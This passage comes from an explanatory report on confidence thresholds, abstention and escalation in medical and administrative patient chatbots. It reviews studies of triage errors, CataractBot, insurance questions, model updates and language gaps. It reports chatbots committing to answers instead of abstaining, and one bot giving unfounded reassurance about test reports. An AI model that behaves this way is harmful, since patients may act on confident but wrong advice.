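- the question without key details, which GPT-4.1-mini had picked out and removed
- the question without those details and with the option to abstain.

They measured uncertainty with a conformal method, which lists the answers that remain plausible instead of setting a threshold. The list is made long enough to include the right answer at least 90% of the time. A list with one answer means the model is confident, and a longer list means it is less confident.

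Removing key details made most models only slightly less certain, but adding the option to abstain had a much larger effect. Accurate models still often answered when they should have abstained, and larger models were not consistently better. Showing models worked examples or asking them to reason step by step changed little.

This is the opposite of what should happen with the fever message. The advice is dangerous without the age, so uncertainty should rise sharply when the age is missing. However, two features of the test may exaggerate the contrast. An extra option can lengthen the list of plausible answers just by adding one more candidate. And if GPT-4.1-mini sometimes removed details that weren't essential, the models were right to stay confident in those cases. A clinic can still easily apply the result by giving the model an explicit way to reply that it doesn't know enough.

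A second test, MedQAbstain, supports the same conclusion. Cocchieri and colleagues introduced it in *LLMs (almost) never abstain under medical uncertainty*. According to *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026), the test showed that current models often commit to an answer even when they have an explicit option to abstain.

### Asking the patient or escalating

Yang and Wu argue that abstention combines cases where the patient can supply the missing fact with cases that need a clinician even if the patient adds more information.

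Suppose again that a review costs $5, and that wrongly reassuring the parent of a newborn with a fever costs $50,000 on average. Sending the standard advice to all 1,000 parents has an expected cost of 0.02 × $50,000, or $1,000 per message. Escalating every message costs $5 per message. If the chatbot asks how old the baby is and escalates only the messages about newborns, the cost is 0.02 × $5, or 10 cents per message, plus the slight trouble of answering. Asking a question is by far the best choice here, but only if the question is about age rather than, say, a cough.

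Yang and Wu tested whether models can make this choice. They presented each of 50 synthetic patients four times, with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the evidence revealed, which gave 200 situations. The models weren't told how much was hidden. They could give a diagnosis, request one more fact, or defer to a clinician. A model that requested a fact then had to diagnose or defer.

In 137 of the 200 situations, at least one of Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra chose a different action from the others. Qwen requested more evidence in half the cases even after all of it had been revealed. Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had three-quarters of the evidence.

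Qwen's questions were not clearly better than random ones. Yang and Wu compared the fact Qwen chose with one drawn at random from those still hidden, in the 105 situations where it asked and there was something to learn. Qwen gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after a chosen fact and 57% of the time after a random one. But 65% of its diagnoses were right after a chosen fact, compared with 67% after a random one. The chosen facts may have made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis without making its diagnoses more accurate.

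They also ran Qwen on the same 200 situations with only two choices, to diagnose or abstain:

| Qwen's choices | Diagnoses given | Right | Wrong | Error rate among those given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose or abstain | 137 | 105 | 32 | 23% |
| Diagnose, ask or defer | 108 | 78 | 30 | 28% |

When Qwen had the option to ask a question, it gave 27 fewer right diagnoses and only two fewer wrong ones. Withholding the same number of diagnoses at random would have removed about seven wrong ones. The result was even worse in the 150 situations where some evidence was still hidden and asking could have helped, with five more wrong diagnoses than before. Where all the evidence had been revealed, there were seven fewer, partly because Qwen so often asked a question that nobody could answer.

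The test covered only one model, which could ask one question per case, and the change in wrong diagnoses was not statistically significant. Nobody had established which action was best in each situation. Still, a clinic shouldn't assume that a model allowed to ask questions will ask good ones. For common problems, clinicians can write the questions themselves. For example, every message about a child's fever could prompt a question about the child's age.

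Patients may also not give the important facts until several messages in, so a score based on the first message can soon be out of date. Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026), in *DoC*, trained a small model to decide, as a medical conversation went on, whether to name a diagnosis or wait. They compared it with other systems built on the same model, including two that named a diagnosis as soon as their confidence passed 0.5. The new system's first diagnosis was right in 76.7% of simulated emergency calls and 51.2% of recorded practice interviews, more often than any of the others. This favours learning when to wait over using a fixed threshold, although 0.5 is lower than a cautious clinic would use. These conversations also had a clinician asking the questions, and a patient texting alone doesn't have one.

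### People using chatbots

In the largest of these studies, real people decided what to tell the chatbot. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK for a randomised trial published in February 2026. Each participant played a patient in one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. They named possible causes and chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now old models. A control group used their usual methods at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

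When tested alone with the full scenario, the chatbots named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action just as often as these participants and was better at naming conditions.

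In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, down from about 95%. Participants had often left out necessary information. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, and the participant added symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

The second loss was larger. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but participants included one in their final answers only about a third of the time. Participants weren't entirely at fault, because the chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only 34% of these were relevant.

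The trial did not test a confidence threshold, but it shows how much one could achieve. A threshold might help with the first loss, if confidence falls when a message is incomplete. It can do little about the second, because a patient can ignore or misunderstand a correct answer that deserved a high confidence score. A clinic that measures only whether its chatbot's answers are correct would miss the second loss.

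Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Generating several replies to the second participant and comparing them might reveal this instability, but not if they all gave the same dangerous advice.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether easier tests would have predicted these failures. The chatbots' scores on exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well people did with them. Language models playing the patients got better results than the real participants, and their results were only weakly related to the human ones. A threshold set using exam questions or simulated patients may therefore work differently on real messages. Even this trial is an imperfect guide, because its participants had a written description of their symptoms,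 while real patients first have to decide what counts as a symptom.

### Emergencies in ChatGPT Health

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested a newer product, which OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026. They gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations, and collected 960 responses. Three doctors had independently sorted the cases into four levels of urgency, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

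ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. It advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. It also over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases. Ramaswamy told Digital Health, in *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, that the chatbot did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions but struggled with subtler ones.

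This study did not test a confidence threshold either, so we can't tell whether the dangerous answers would have had low confidence scores. To cut the rate of under-triaged emergencies from 52% to 5%, a threshold would have to catch about nine in ten of these errors. GPT-4o's token probability came close to that rate on exam questions, but those are easier to score than patients' messages. A fixed red-flag rule is a more obvious safeguard for emergencies that software can recognise from the message.

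Some of the failures might be detectable without a confidence score. Digital Health Insights reports a case in which ChatGPT Health described the danger of early respiratory failure in its explanation but advised waiting. A second program could compare the explanation with the recommendation and escalate the answer when they conflict.

In the peer review file for Ramaswamy's paper, the first reviewer called the design and analysis rigorous, but suggested that the tendency towards middling levels of urgency probably reflects the data such models learn from. *ChatGPT Health misses many medical emergencies, study finds*, a brief news summary from The Gentle Light, reports that OpenAI said it welcomes independent research, which leaves open whether the company accepts the 52% figure.

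In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) offer a more substantial reply. They argue that part of the measured failure comes from making the model choose a lettered option. In their earlier tests of an emergency asthma case, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models were right at most 24% of the time when they had to pick a letter, but every time when they replied in their own words. Two Claude models didn't have this problem.

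The effect was much smaller across all the scenarios. Accuracy was 70.1% with natural conversation and 63.6% with the structured test. Among three small open models in the newer study, free replies improved one by 17 percentage points and worsened another by 10. Forced choice therefore probably explains some of the 52%, but these tests used other models, so they can't show how much. They also don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe in ordinary conversation.

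The objection also matters for clinics, because many ask a model for this kind of label. PROMPTS, for example, assigns each message a priority level. If a model can be wrong when forced to pick a label but right when it replies freely, a clinic should test the model in the format its routing software uses.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also looked inside the small models for the point at which the answer goes wrong. A simple classifier could identify emergencies from a model's internal activity with an AUROC of at least 0.95, whether the model was about to pick a letter or write a reply. The signal was weaker at the point where the model chose its letter. Token probability is calculated at that point, so it may miss an emergency that was detectable earlier. This is still tentative because the analysis covers only 60 cases and none of the large commercial models.

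Some free replies didn't fit a single level of urgency. Gemma 3 12B sometimes gave conditional advice, such as to go to the emergency room if blood pressure was above 180/120, to a same-day clinic if it was somewhat lower, and otherwise to have it checked within two weeks. The main scoring had to turn each such reply into one letter. In a clinic, the chatbot could ask the patient for her reading.

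## What is known about appointments, insurance and other administrative questions?

In the patient service with the most detailed published results, the chatbot did worse on administrative questions than on medical ones. A wrong answer about opening hours seems harmless compared with a wrong dose, but small mistakes still matter if the chatbot makes them often.

### CataractBot at an eye hospital

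The CataractBot chatbot ran for 24 weeks at Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore. Sachdeva and colleagues analysed 1,992 messages from 154 patients and 164 attendants, the people who accompany and care for them. Of these messages, 1,268 were medical questions, 529 were logistical (administrative) questions and 195 were small talk. Five doctors and two patient coordinators checked the chatbot's answers.

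The bot took about nine seconds to send its unverified answer. The doctor or coordinator could then approve it, reject it or pass it to the other group. An expert who rejected an answer typed a correction, which the software merged with the original to make a new reply. If nobody had checked an answer within three hours, a second expert received it too. After six hours both got a reminder.

| | Medical | Logistical |
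|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,268 | 529 |
| Judged accurate and complete | 84.5% | 69.5% |
| Bot replied "I don't know" | 9.3% | 23.3% |
| Went to the second expert | 51.7% | 69.0% |
| Average time to verification | 159 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Left unverified | 1.3% | 25.1% |

The accuracy figures leave out answers that nobody judged. The published counts imply that doctors judged all but about eight of the medical answers, while nobody judged about 123 of the logistical ones. Of all the questions asked, experts confirmed the answers to about 84% of the medical ones and only 53% of the logistical ones.

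On logistical questions, the bot failed mostly because it had no answer, so the gap in accuracy doesn't mean that it told patients more falsehoods about logistics. Experts could reject an "I don't know" because it isn't an accurate and complete answer, and such replies made up 45% of all the answers they rejected. They corrected facts less often in logistical answers (2%) than in medical ones (8%).

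An earlier pilot at the same hospital found a similar gap. In *CataractBot*, Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) followed 49 users who sent 343 messages. Doctors approved 70% of the medical answers without changes, and coordinators approved 59% of the logistical ones, though there were only 87 of those.

### Why the bot didn't know

CataractBot searched the hospital's documents for the three passages most relevant to the question and replied "I don't know" if they didn't contain the answer. It didn't use a numeric confidence score to decide when to decline.

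Sachdeva and colleagues attributed 37.5% of these replies to gaps in the documents and 29% to questions about the patient's own case, which the bot couldn't answer without her records. In the pilot, one message in ten asked for a status update such as the time of surgery or discharge, which no leaflet contains.

The hospital could fill the first kind of gap by updating the documents. A senior surgeon reviewed the experts' corrections and added the useful ones, and the share of answers judged accurate and complete rose from 65.6% in the first four weeks to 84.6% in the last four. But when a coordinator told one family to arrive at eight, that answer couldn't be reused for the next family, so the checking didn't reduce the coordinators' future work. Sachdeva and colleagues describe it as repetitive and unrewarding.

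Logistical questions also tended to come in a rush. Users sent 38% of them on the day before surgery, many while waiting for the hospital to phone with a time. One attendant asked when to come to the hospital and then tapped nine of the bot's suggested questions, including one about the inpatient department's phone number. Most of the logistical questions that experts ignored came from this rush, and some were repeats.

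Coordinators sometimes replied by asking for the patient's identification number. The bot couldn't follow a conversation over several turns, so it answered "I don't know" again when the patient sent the number.

Declining to answer protected patients from most invented answers. Sachdeva and colleagues found only five hallucinations in the whole deployment. One was the reply to "Reports?", in which the bot also said that the surgical team would take "all necessary preventive measures" before surgery. The bot had no access to the patient's records, so it could not check where her test reports were. A patient who believed the team already had them might leave them at home.

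A numeric score might have caught that reply, but it might also have missed it. Hospitals usually do pass test reports to the surgical team, so the model could have produced the same reassuring sentence in draft after draft.

### Insurance and finding a doctor

Insurance questions can also be general or about one person's plan, and the second kind is hard even for trained people. For *Accuracy of Medicare Information Provided by State Health Insurance Assistance Programs*, Dugan, Peterson and colleagues (2025) had researchers contact free counselling services in 16 states, posing as people who needed advice about Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Counsellors answered accurately 94.3% of the time when asked how traditional Medicare differs from Medicare Advantage, its privately run alternative, but 26.1% of the time when asked whether a particular clinician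 was in a particular plan's network.

Inaccurate responses averaged just 6.7%, according to the longer abstract in InsuranceNewsNet's *New findings from Boston University in the area of health and medicine*, so that second figure doesn't mean that the counsellors misled everyone else. Presumably many gave no definite answer or sent the caller elsewhere. If a chatbot escalates a network question to such a counsellor, the patient will reach someone who is careful but may not have the answer either.

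There is much less research on chatbots and insurance. An early study, *ChatGPT, What Is a Deductible?* (Langston, Charness and Boot, 2023), compared two language models and two voice assistants with Medicare beneficiaries on Medicare terms and general knowledge. Google Assistant did significantly worse than the beneficiaries. These questions have the same right answer for everybody, so a good result would be weak evidence that a chatbot can explain a particular patient's bill.

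Choice Mutual, which sells insurance, judged 87% of Google's AI-written search summaries about Medicare to be correct. This result deserves little weight because the company ran the test itself, in its own market.

World Journal's *向AI諮詢醫療保險計畫 小心這5種錯誤*, a Chinese-language news report from October 2026, lists the kinds of mistake that David Bynon, who publishes Medicare data, found in two months of informal tests of AI systems. The systems gave 2026 costs for 2027 plans, offered plans in counties where nobody could buy them, and invented benefits. In one test the user was about to turn 65, had diabetes and also qualified for Medicaid, the scheme for people on low incomes. The system correctly identified that he needed a plan for people with both Medicare and Medicaid, but then sent him to a page of ordinary plans, which were real and correctly described but wrong for him.

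Bynon runs his own Medicare information site, and the report gives no error rates. Still, these mistakes are all answers that would be right for another year or place, such as a 2026 premium that was correct last year or a plan sold in the next county.

Older chatbots made similar mistakes when asked to find a doctor. *Bias and Inaccuracy in AI Chatbot Ophthalmologist Recommendations* tested ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google Bard by asking each for four good ophthalmologists in each of the 20 largest US cities. Many of the doctors the chatbots named had a different specialty or worked somewhere else. Those products are long out of date, and newer ones can search the web, which should help if they find the right page.

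### Nobody seems to have measured confidence

Studies have used AUROC to measure how well confidence scores separate right from wrong answers on medical exams. No published study appears to have tested this for a chatbot's answers to patients' administrative questions, such as those about appointments, bills or benefits.

*Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025), one of two works that come close to this topic, collects laws, contracts and medical policies that govern what US insurers must pay for. It reports AUROCs for models that sort cases into three classes, which is a different task from scoring a chatbot's own answers.

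The other work tested escalation without a confidence score. *Enhancing Pharmacy IT Support with a Conversational AI Agent*, a master's thesis (Ståhlberg, 2025), tested a Microsoft Copilot assistant on 100 support questions based on real requests from Finnish pharmacy staff. It had written rules for escalating anything that was risky, undocumented or beyond the user's permissions. The assistant did well on reports and billing, where the steps were stable and documented, and less well where the right answer depended on the current state of a system it couldn't inspect. On questions about dose dispensing, it made the right decision about escalation only 40% of the time. These were software support questions, but some had safety consequences. The thesis included few dose-dispensing questions, Ståhlberg did the scoring alone, and the users were staff rather than patients.

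The evidence is surprisingly thin, given that administrative answers are easier to check than medical ones. A hospital's scheduling system already contains the correct time of every appointment. A clinic could run a week of old questions through its chatbot, record the confidence scores, and compare the answers with the schedule as it stood at the time, without needing a doctor to review them.

A clinic shouldn't assume that a confidence threshold chosen on exam questions will work for administrative questions until someone has tested it on them. A model could have learned the facts in an exam during training, but many administrative facts were never in its training data or have changed since.

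### What a model can know about one clinic

A language model learns what is common, so it may have learned from thousands of clinic websites that most clinics close at five. It is much less likely to have learned that a particular clinic closes at four on Fridays, and its training data cannot show that the clinic will close at noon tomorrow because the heating has failed. Insurance information also goes out of date. *Can AI help you shop for health insurance*, a guide on healthinsurance.org, notes that premiums, plan designs and limits on what patients pay all change every year.

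Suppose a model has only the information that 80% of clinics like the one it serves close at five, so it answers "five o'clock" with 80% confidence. That score is perfectly calibrated across all those clinics. But if its own clinic closes at four, every one of these answers is wrong, with the same score as the right answers given elsewhere. No threshold would get patients the right time without a clerk's help. At 70%, they would all get the wrong time, and at 90%, they would all wait for a clerk.

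Asking the model for several drafts wouldn't change this, since they would probably all give the most common closing time. The problem arises mainly with questions that have a plausible standard answer. If a patient asks how much of her deductible (the amount she must pay before her insurance starts to) is left, a good model may well detect that it lacks this information and give a low confidence score.

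### Lookup instead of a threshold

A clerk who receives an escalated question about closing time answers it by checking the timetable. Software can do the same before it drafts an answer. A live lookup helps more with these questions than a better confidence score, because it supplies the missing fact, while a confidence threshold only determines whether the chatbot or a staff member answers.

CataractBot shows that escalation alone does little to help patients. On many questions about surgery times, the bot declined to guess and involved a coordinator, as it would have with an ideal confidence threshold. The patients still didn't know when to come, and staff left a quarter of all logistical questions unverified.

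Sachdeva and colleagues propose letting the bot query the hospital's patient management system, although its designers had deliberately kept the bot separate from scheduling and medical records. Ramjee and colleagues explain that language models can memorise personal details from training data and later output them. That risk is smaller if the software only puts a patient's record into the prompt and no one trains a model on it, but the company that runs the model still receives the data. Three pilot users said they were glad the bot couldn't see their records. Sachdeva and colleagues want patients to control what they share and to have another way to get an answer.

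Medicare already points people to apps that answer administrative questions. *Conversational artificial intelligence (AI) apps*, a page on Medicare's official website, describes apps that connect to a person's Medicare information once they have proved their identity and given permission. Its sample questions include which doctors are in the person's network and what their hospital bill means. The page warns that the apps can make mistakes.

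Some of those mistakes will come from looking up the wrong record. *Introducing Axlerod* (2026) tested a chatbot that retrieves policy details for insurance agents, in a field that includes car insurance, and it answered 1,118 of 1,200 questions correctly:

| Question | Correct |
|---|---|
| Which bill plan is the policy on? | 99.3% |
| Is the policy enrolled in automatic payment? | 99.0% |
| Which vehicles does it cover? | 93.7% |
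| What is the policy number? | 80.7% |

If there were 300 questions of each type, which fits these percentages, 58 of the 82 errors came from identifying the policy number. Reading a fact from a policy was much easier than finding the right policy. The developers ran this test themselves, with many scripted questions, and it didn't cover health insurance or involve patients. But a hospital has the same problem if two patients named Maria Lopez have surgery on the same day. The chatbot might give one of them the other's surgery time, and that answer would match a real record.

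A chatbot's source can also be wrong. In *Assessing access to cardiologists and endocrinologists in the Texas ACA market*, callers tried to book appointments with doctors listed by insurers in the state's individual insurance market. They encountered directory errors in 27% of calls about cardiologists and 25% of calls about endocrinologists. A chatbot that looked up the same directories would repeat the errors. In the CataractBot pilot, the surgeon who maintained the documents approved a hospital phone number with an extra digit, and the bot gave it to three users before anyone fixed it.

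For lookups, the best signals for escalation are simple ones that the software can check without a confidence score from the model. A clerk should take over if the search finds no appointment or finds two, or if the timetable is six months old. A confidence score is still useful for working out what the patient is asking, for instance whether "my appointment" means the scan or the follow-up.

### When a wrong time harms a patient

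Confidence thresholds based on the consequences of an error are lower for appointment questions because missing an appointment has minor consequences. This reasoning fails if the patient uses the answer to decide when to eat or take a tablet.

Suppose a patient is due to have surgery under general anaesthetic at 2 p.m. Her hospital doesn't allow solid food for six hours beforehand, because food in the stomach can come up and enter the lungs. The day before the surgery, the hospital moves it to 9 a.m. She asks the chatbot whether she can have breakfast, and it uses the old time and tells her she can eat until 8 a.m., so she has toast at 7:30, an hour and a half before her surgery.

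If a patient eats breakfast before an operation and nobody asks about it, the hospital won't know to postpone, and the patient could inhale food while unconscious. A patient with diabetes who takes insulin and fasts for a morning operation that has moved to the afternoon is also in danger, because their blood sugar may drop seriously.

The chatbot applied the medical rule, a six-hour fast, correctly in both cases. The error was in the appointment time, which most clinics would class as administrative. A checker that compared the answer with the hospital's fasting leaflet would miss this error.

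Staff don't keep medical and administrative questions apart either. Doctors and coordinators using CataractBot redirected about 6% of questions to each other, and nearly nine in ten of these went from a doctor to a coordinator. Sachdeva and colleagues examined 60 redirected questions and found that the bot had sorted all of them correctly and that doctors were handing over medical questions they considered simple, such as what light meal to eat before surgery. In the pilot, an attendant asked whether the patient could postpone surgery until February or needed it immediately, which is a scheduling request that only someone who knows the state of the eye can answer.

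Wrong contact details can also delay care. In *Impact of COVID-19 on Gynecologic Oncology Wait Times*, nearly 20% of publicly listed phone numbers for cancer specialists didn't lead to a clinic that could book an appointment. The paper cites work by Locatelli and colleagues in which outdated phone lists led patients to put off care or go to an emergency room. The extra digit in CataractBot's phone number could have delayed care for someone with sudden pain after eye surgery.

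A clinic can reduce this risk by treating any question about preparing for a procedure as medical, even if it mentions only a time. It can also have the software use the current schedule and a clinician-approved rule to calculate when the patient must stop eating, then text the patient again whenever the appointment moves.

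## When does a threshold that worked stop working?

Senoglu and colleagues point out that a system's threshold must be set before the system receives the cases it will sort. A clinic normally chooses the threshold by testing one model, with one prompt, on messages from one group of patients. If any of these changes, the same threshold can let through far more errors or send far more work to staff.

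### A new model

Suppose a hospital tests its chatbot on 1,000 questions about appointments and sets the threshold at 90. The supplier then replaces the model. Both models answer the same 900 questions correctly and rank all 1,000 in the same order of confidence, but the new one gives higher confidence scores. The scores in the table are invented.

| Confidence score | Old model: answers (wrong) | New model: answers (wrong) |
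|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | 50 (30) | 0 |
| 80–89 | 100 (30) | 50 (30) |
| 90–94 | 200 (25) | 100 (30) |
| 95–97 | 250 (11) | 200 (25) |
| 98–100 | 400 (4) | 650 (15) |

The threshold sends 150 answers to staff with the old model, 60 of them wrong, and 50 with the new one, 30 of them wrong. Wrong answers that reach patients rise from 40 to 70, although the new model is just as accurate and just as good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Moving the threshold to 95 would restore the old result.

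A drop in scores would overload the staff. If answers that used to score 90 to 94 now scored in the 80s, the same threshold would escalate 350 answers instead of 150.

Real models may differ like this too. Boie and colleagues caution that each model expresses certainty in its own way, which they think may explain some of the calibration differences they measured.

Two models with similar average confidence aren't necessarily interchangeable, because the same threshold can flag different questions for each. In the specialist examination that Jaworski and colleagues used, GPT-4o's average confidence was 9.43 out of 10 and GPT-5's was 9.40. GPT-4o's confidence was below 9 on eight questions and GPT-5's was below 9 on 13, but only five questions were in both groups. On question 26, both models chose the same wrong answer, with a confidence of 10 for GPT-4o and 7 for GPT-5.

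The problem also affects scores other than stated confidence. Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, trained five small language models to decide when to offer a hint during a conversation. On the same data, the models' best thresholds ranged from 0.13 to 0.62. Even the two models from Google's Gemma family differed, at 0.13 and 0.24.

A threshold can stop working when a model's confidence changes, even if the change is an improvement. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), models labeled anonymous writing samples with details such as the author's age. GPT-4o averaged 86% confidence and got 25% right. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same company about two years later, averaged 64% confidence and got 63% right. If a clinic kept an 80% threshold after such a change, its chatbot would probably escalate many more answers to staff, including many correct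 ones. Not all newer models change in this way. DeepSeek V4 was among the most confident models in the study and, when it had no information about the authors, the least accurate.

The clinic may not know that its model has changed. Companies that host models rarely publish version identifiers or detailed notes on updates, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026). If the review queue suddenly shrinks, the cause could be a new model, a new safety policy, a change in the supplier's software or ordinary randomness.

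Clinics that retrain a model themselves at least know when it changed, but their old test results may no longer apply. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to choose between answering a question and passing it to a stronger system. The labels recorded which questions each model could answer before training. The simplest training method cut performance on science questions, some of which concerned health, to about 20% of its original level on average. As one model's ability declined, its choices increasingly matched the outdated labels. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded models for choosing correctly, left their ability almost unchanged.

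A second model that checks the chatbot's drafts can change too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared old and new versions of models used as graders. Switching versions changed more verdicts than rerunning the same version, by 12 percentage points for Qwen and 35 for Gemma.

### Testing an update

Clinics can catch much of this by keeping a fixed set of questions with known answers and running it through each new version before patients use it. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of what has changed:

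D = requests with a different outcome ÷ all requests

The outcome here is whether the system answers, abstains or escalates. In the invented example, 100 of the 1,000 answers change from escalated to sent, so D is 0.10. Some of those changes may be improvements, but staff know which 100 cases to inspect.

D stays at zero if the old version confidently gave the right clinic address and the new one confidently gives a wrong one, because the outcome is "answer" both times. Staff therefore also have to check whether the answers are correct, and can't rely on the new version's confidence score to do this. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), whose tests included mathematics and programming problems, found no signal that reliably predicted which answers an update would break.

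### A new prompt

A threshold on token probabilities may stop working when a clinic rewrites its prompt, perhaps to make replies shorter or friendlier, even if the model stays the same. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and recalculated the probability of the same words after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had produced the answers by asking for a best guess and the chance that it was right.

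The order of the scores also changed, so a clinic couldn't fix the problem by moving the threshold. The AUROC, averaged over 20 combinations of model and question set, rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Most of the effect came from the wording of the instruction.

That is an extreme comparison, because a live chatbot would normally calculate the probability under the prompt it had just used. When the prompt already asked for a short answer, also asking for a confidence score changed the AUROC by only about 0.05. None of the questions came from patients, but the result is a good reason to rerun the fixed questions after every edit to the prompt.

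The first triage system at Noora Health, a non-profit that supports a messaging service for families in India, prompted a language model with a list of danger signs. Noora Health found that any change to the prompt risked making the results worse, according to *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026).

### Patients who write differently

Exam questions use correct spelling and a standard script, but many patients don't. In India, people often type their own language in the Latin alphabet. A woman asking in Hindi for advice about her eighth month of pregnancy might write "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye". *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) studied WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal health organisation and found that 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were romanized.

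Researchers asked eight models to sort 3,153 messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with insufficient information. Every model did worst on romanized text. Among the better models, scores on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms were on average 1 to 8 points lower for romanized text than for native script, and for Nepali the drop reached 24 points. To check whether the script itself was responsible, the researchers had GPT-4o put 453 English health prompts into both native and romanized script. The models still scored 5.4 points lower on the romanized versions, on average.

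The kinds of error matter for escalation. These are averages for four of the best models on the real messages:

| | English | Native script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies labelled non-emergency | 16.1% | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergencies labelled insufficient information | 15.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Non-emergencies given either of the other labels | 22.7% | 16.6% | 32.6% |

If a service sends both emergencies and unclear messages to staff, women who write in romanized text are no more likely to have an emergency missed than women who write in native script. Romanized messages take more staff time, however, because a third of the harmless ones also go to a person, twice the share for native script. If the chatbot instead answers every unclear message with a request for more detail, about one in five romanized emergencies will wait while the woman explains again. The two groups also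 sent different messages, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of script.

Khullar and colleagues estimate that the gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at this one organisation. That estimate is too high because they count everyone the organisation's programmes have reached since 2014 as if each had sent a message.

All four models agreed on 66.5% of native-script messages and 56.8% of romanized ones, though the study didn't test a numeric confidence score. For messages labelled "insufficient information", the model also made a second pass, first rewriting the text in its native script. With GPT-4o, this raised the share of romanized emergencies recognised from 64.3% to 69.3%. Rewriting every message reduced the share to 51.7%, so rewriting patients' text isn't necessarily harmless.

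Confidence scores themselves often work less well in languages with little training text. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports a lower average AUROC for these languages in all four of its sets of non-medical results. In one set it was 0.60, compared with 0.78 for languages with plenty of text, and in another it was 0.51, about chance. There is less medical evidence. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, found two small models overconfident on medical exams in both languages. The two exams differed in subject and level, so Mariya doesn't attribute the differences in results to language.

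A single threshold can also divide staff time unevenly between languages. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, pooled questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu and passed the half with the lowest confidence to a larger model. In one test, the share of questions escalated differed by 30 percentage points between languages. English speakers would have lost out most often, with an average of 44% of their questions escalated, compared with 51% to 53% for speakers of the other languages.

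Giving each language the same share of escalations barely reduced overall accuracy, but it didn't noticeably raise accuracy in the worst-served language in any of the nine tests. The models were very small and the questions weren't medical, so the 30-point gap is a reason to measure escalation by language, but its size may not carry over to health chatbots.

### When the average improves and one group doesn't

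Escalation can make the answers a chatbot sends more accurate overall and do nothing for some of its patients. Suppose 800 of a clinic's 1,000 messages come from group A and 200 from group B, who write in a way the model handles badly. These figures are also invented:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no threshold | 93% | 78% | 90% |
| Answers escalated (wrong) | 110 (52) | 40 (8) | 150 (60) |
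| Answers sent (wrong) | 690 (4) | 160 (36) | 850 (40) |
| Accuracy among answers sent | 99.4% | 77.5% | 95.3% |

The threshold works very well for group A, whose wrong answers tend to score low. In group B, wrong answers score as high as right ones, so the threshold does slightly worse than random choice. A clinic that tracks only the last column would consider this a success and miss that the gap between the groups grows from 15 points to about 22, with group B receiving 36 of the 40 unreviewed errors.

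Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found in five collections of images and text that withholding a model's least confident answers can widen accuracy gaps between groups. When a model that judged how pairs of sentences were related withheld the least confident half of its answers, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. When a model identified hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model withheld more answers.

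One of the five collections was medical. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained on X-rays can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then tends to miss fluid in patients who have no tube, who may still need a diagnosis. In this collection, withholding the model's doubtful answers sometimes helped the group it performed worst on and sometimes hurt it.

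Withholding answers did help every group when Jones and colleagues used models trained to be about equally accurate across groups from the start. That training needs data that records each person's group, and a clinic that rents a model can't do the training itself. The clinic can still measure errors for each group and set separate thresholds, as it might for different medical specialties. No published study appears to have repeated Jones and colleagues' test with a language model that answers real patients' messages.

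### The errors nobody marks

Reviewers see only the drafts that the chatbot escalates, so nobody ever marks its confident errors as wrong. This can make a failing threshold look better. In the invented model update, the hospital's figures would change like this:

| Per 1,000 messages | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts reviewed | 150 | 50 |
| Errors corrected | 60 | 30 |
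| Share of reviews that find an error | 40% | 60% |
| Errors sent to patients | 40 | 70 |

The hospital can see only the first three rows, which show less work, fewer errors and less of the nurses' time wasted on the review queue.

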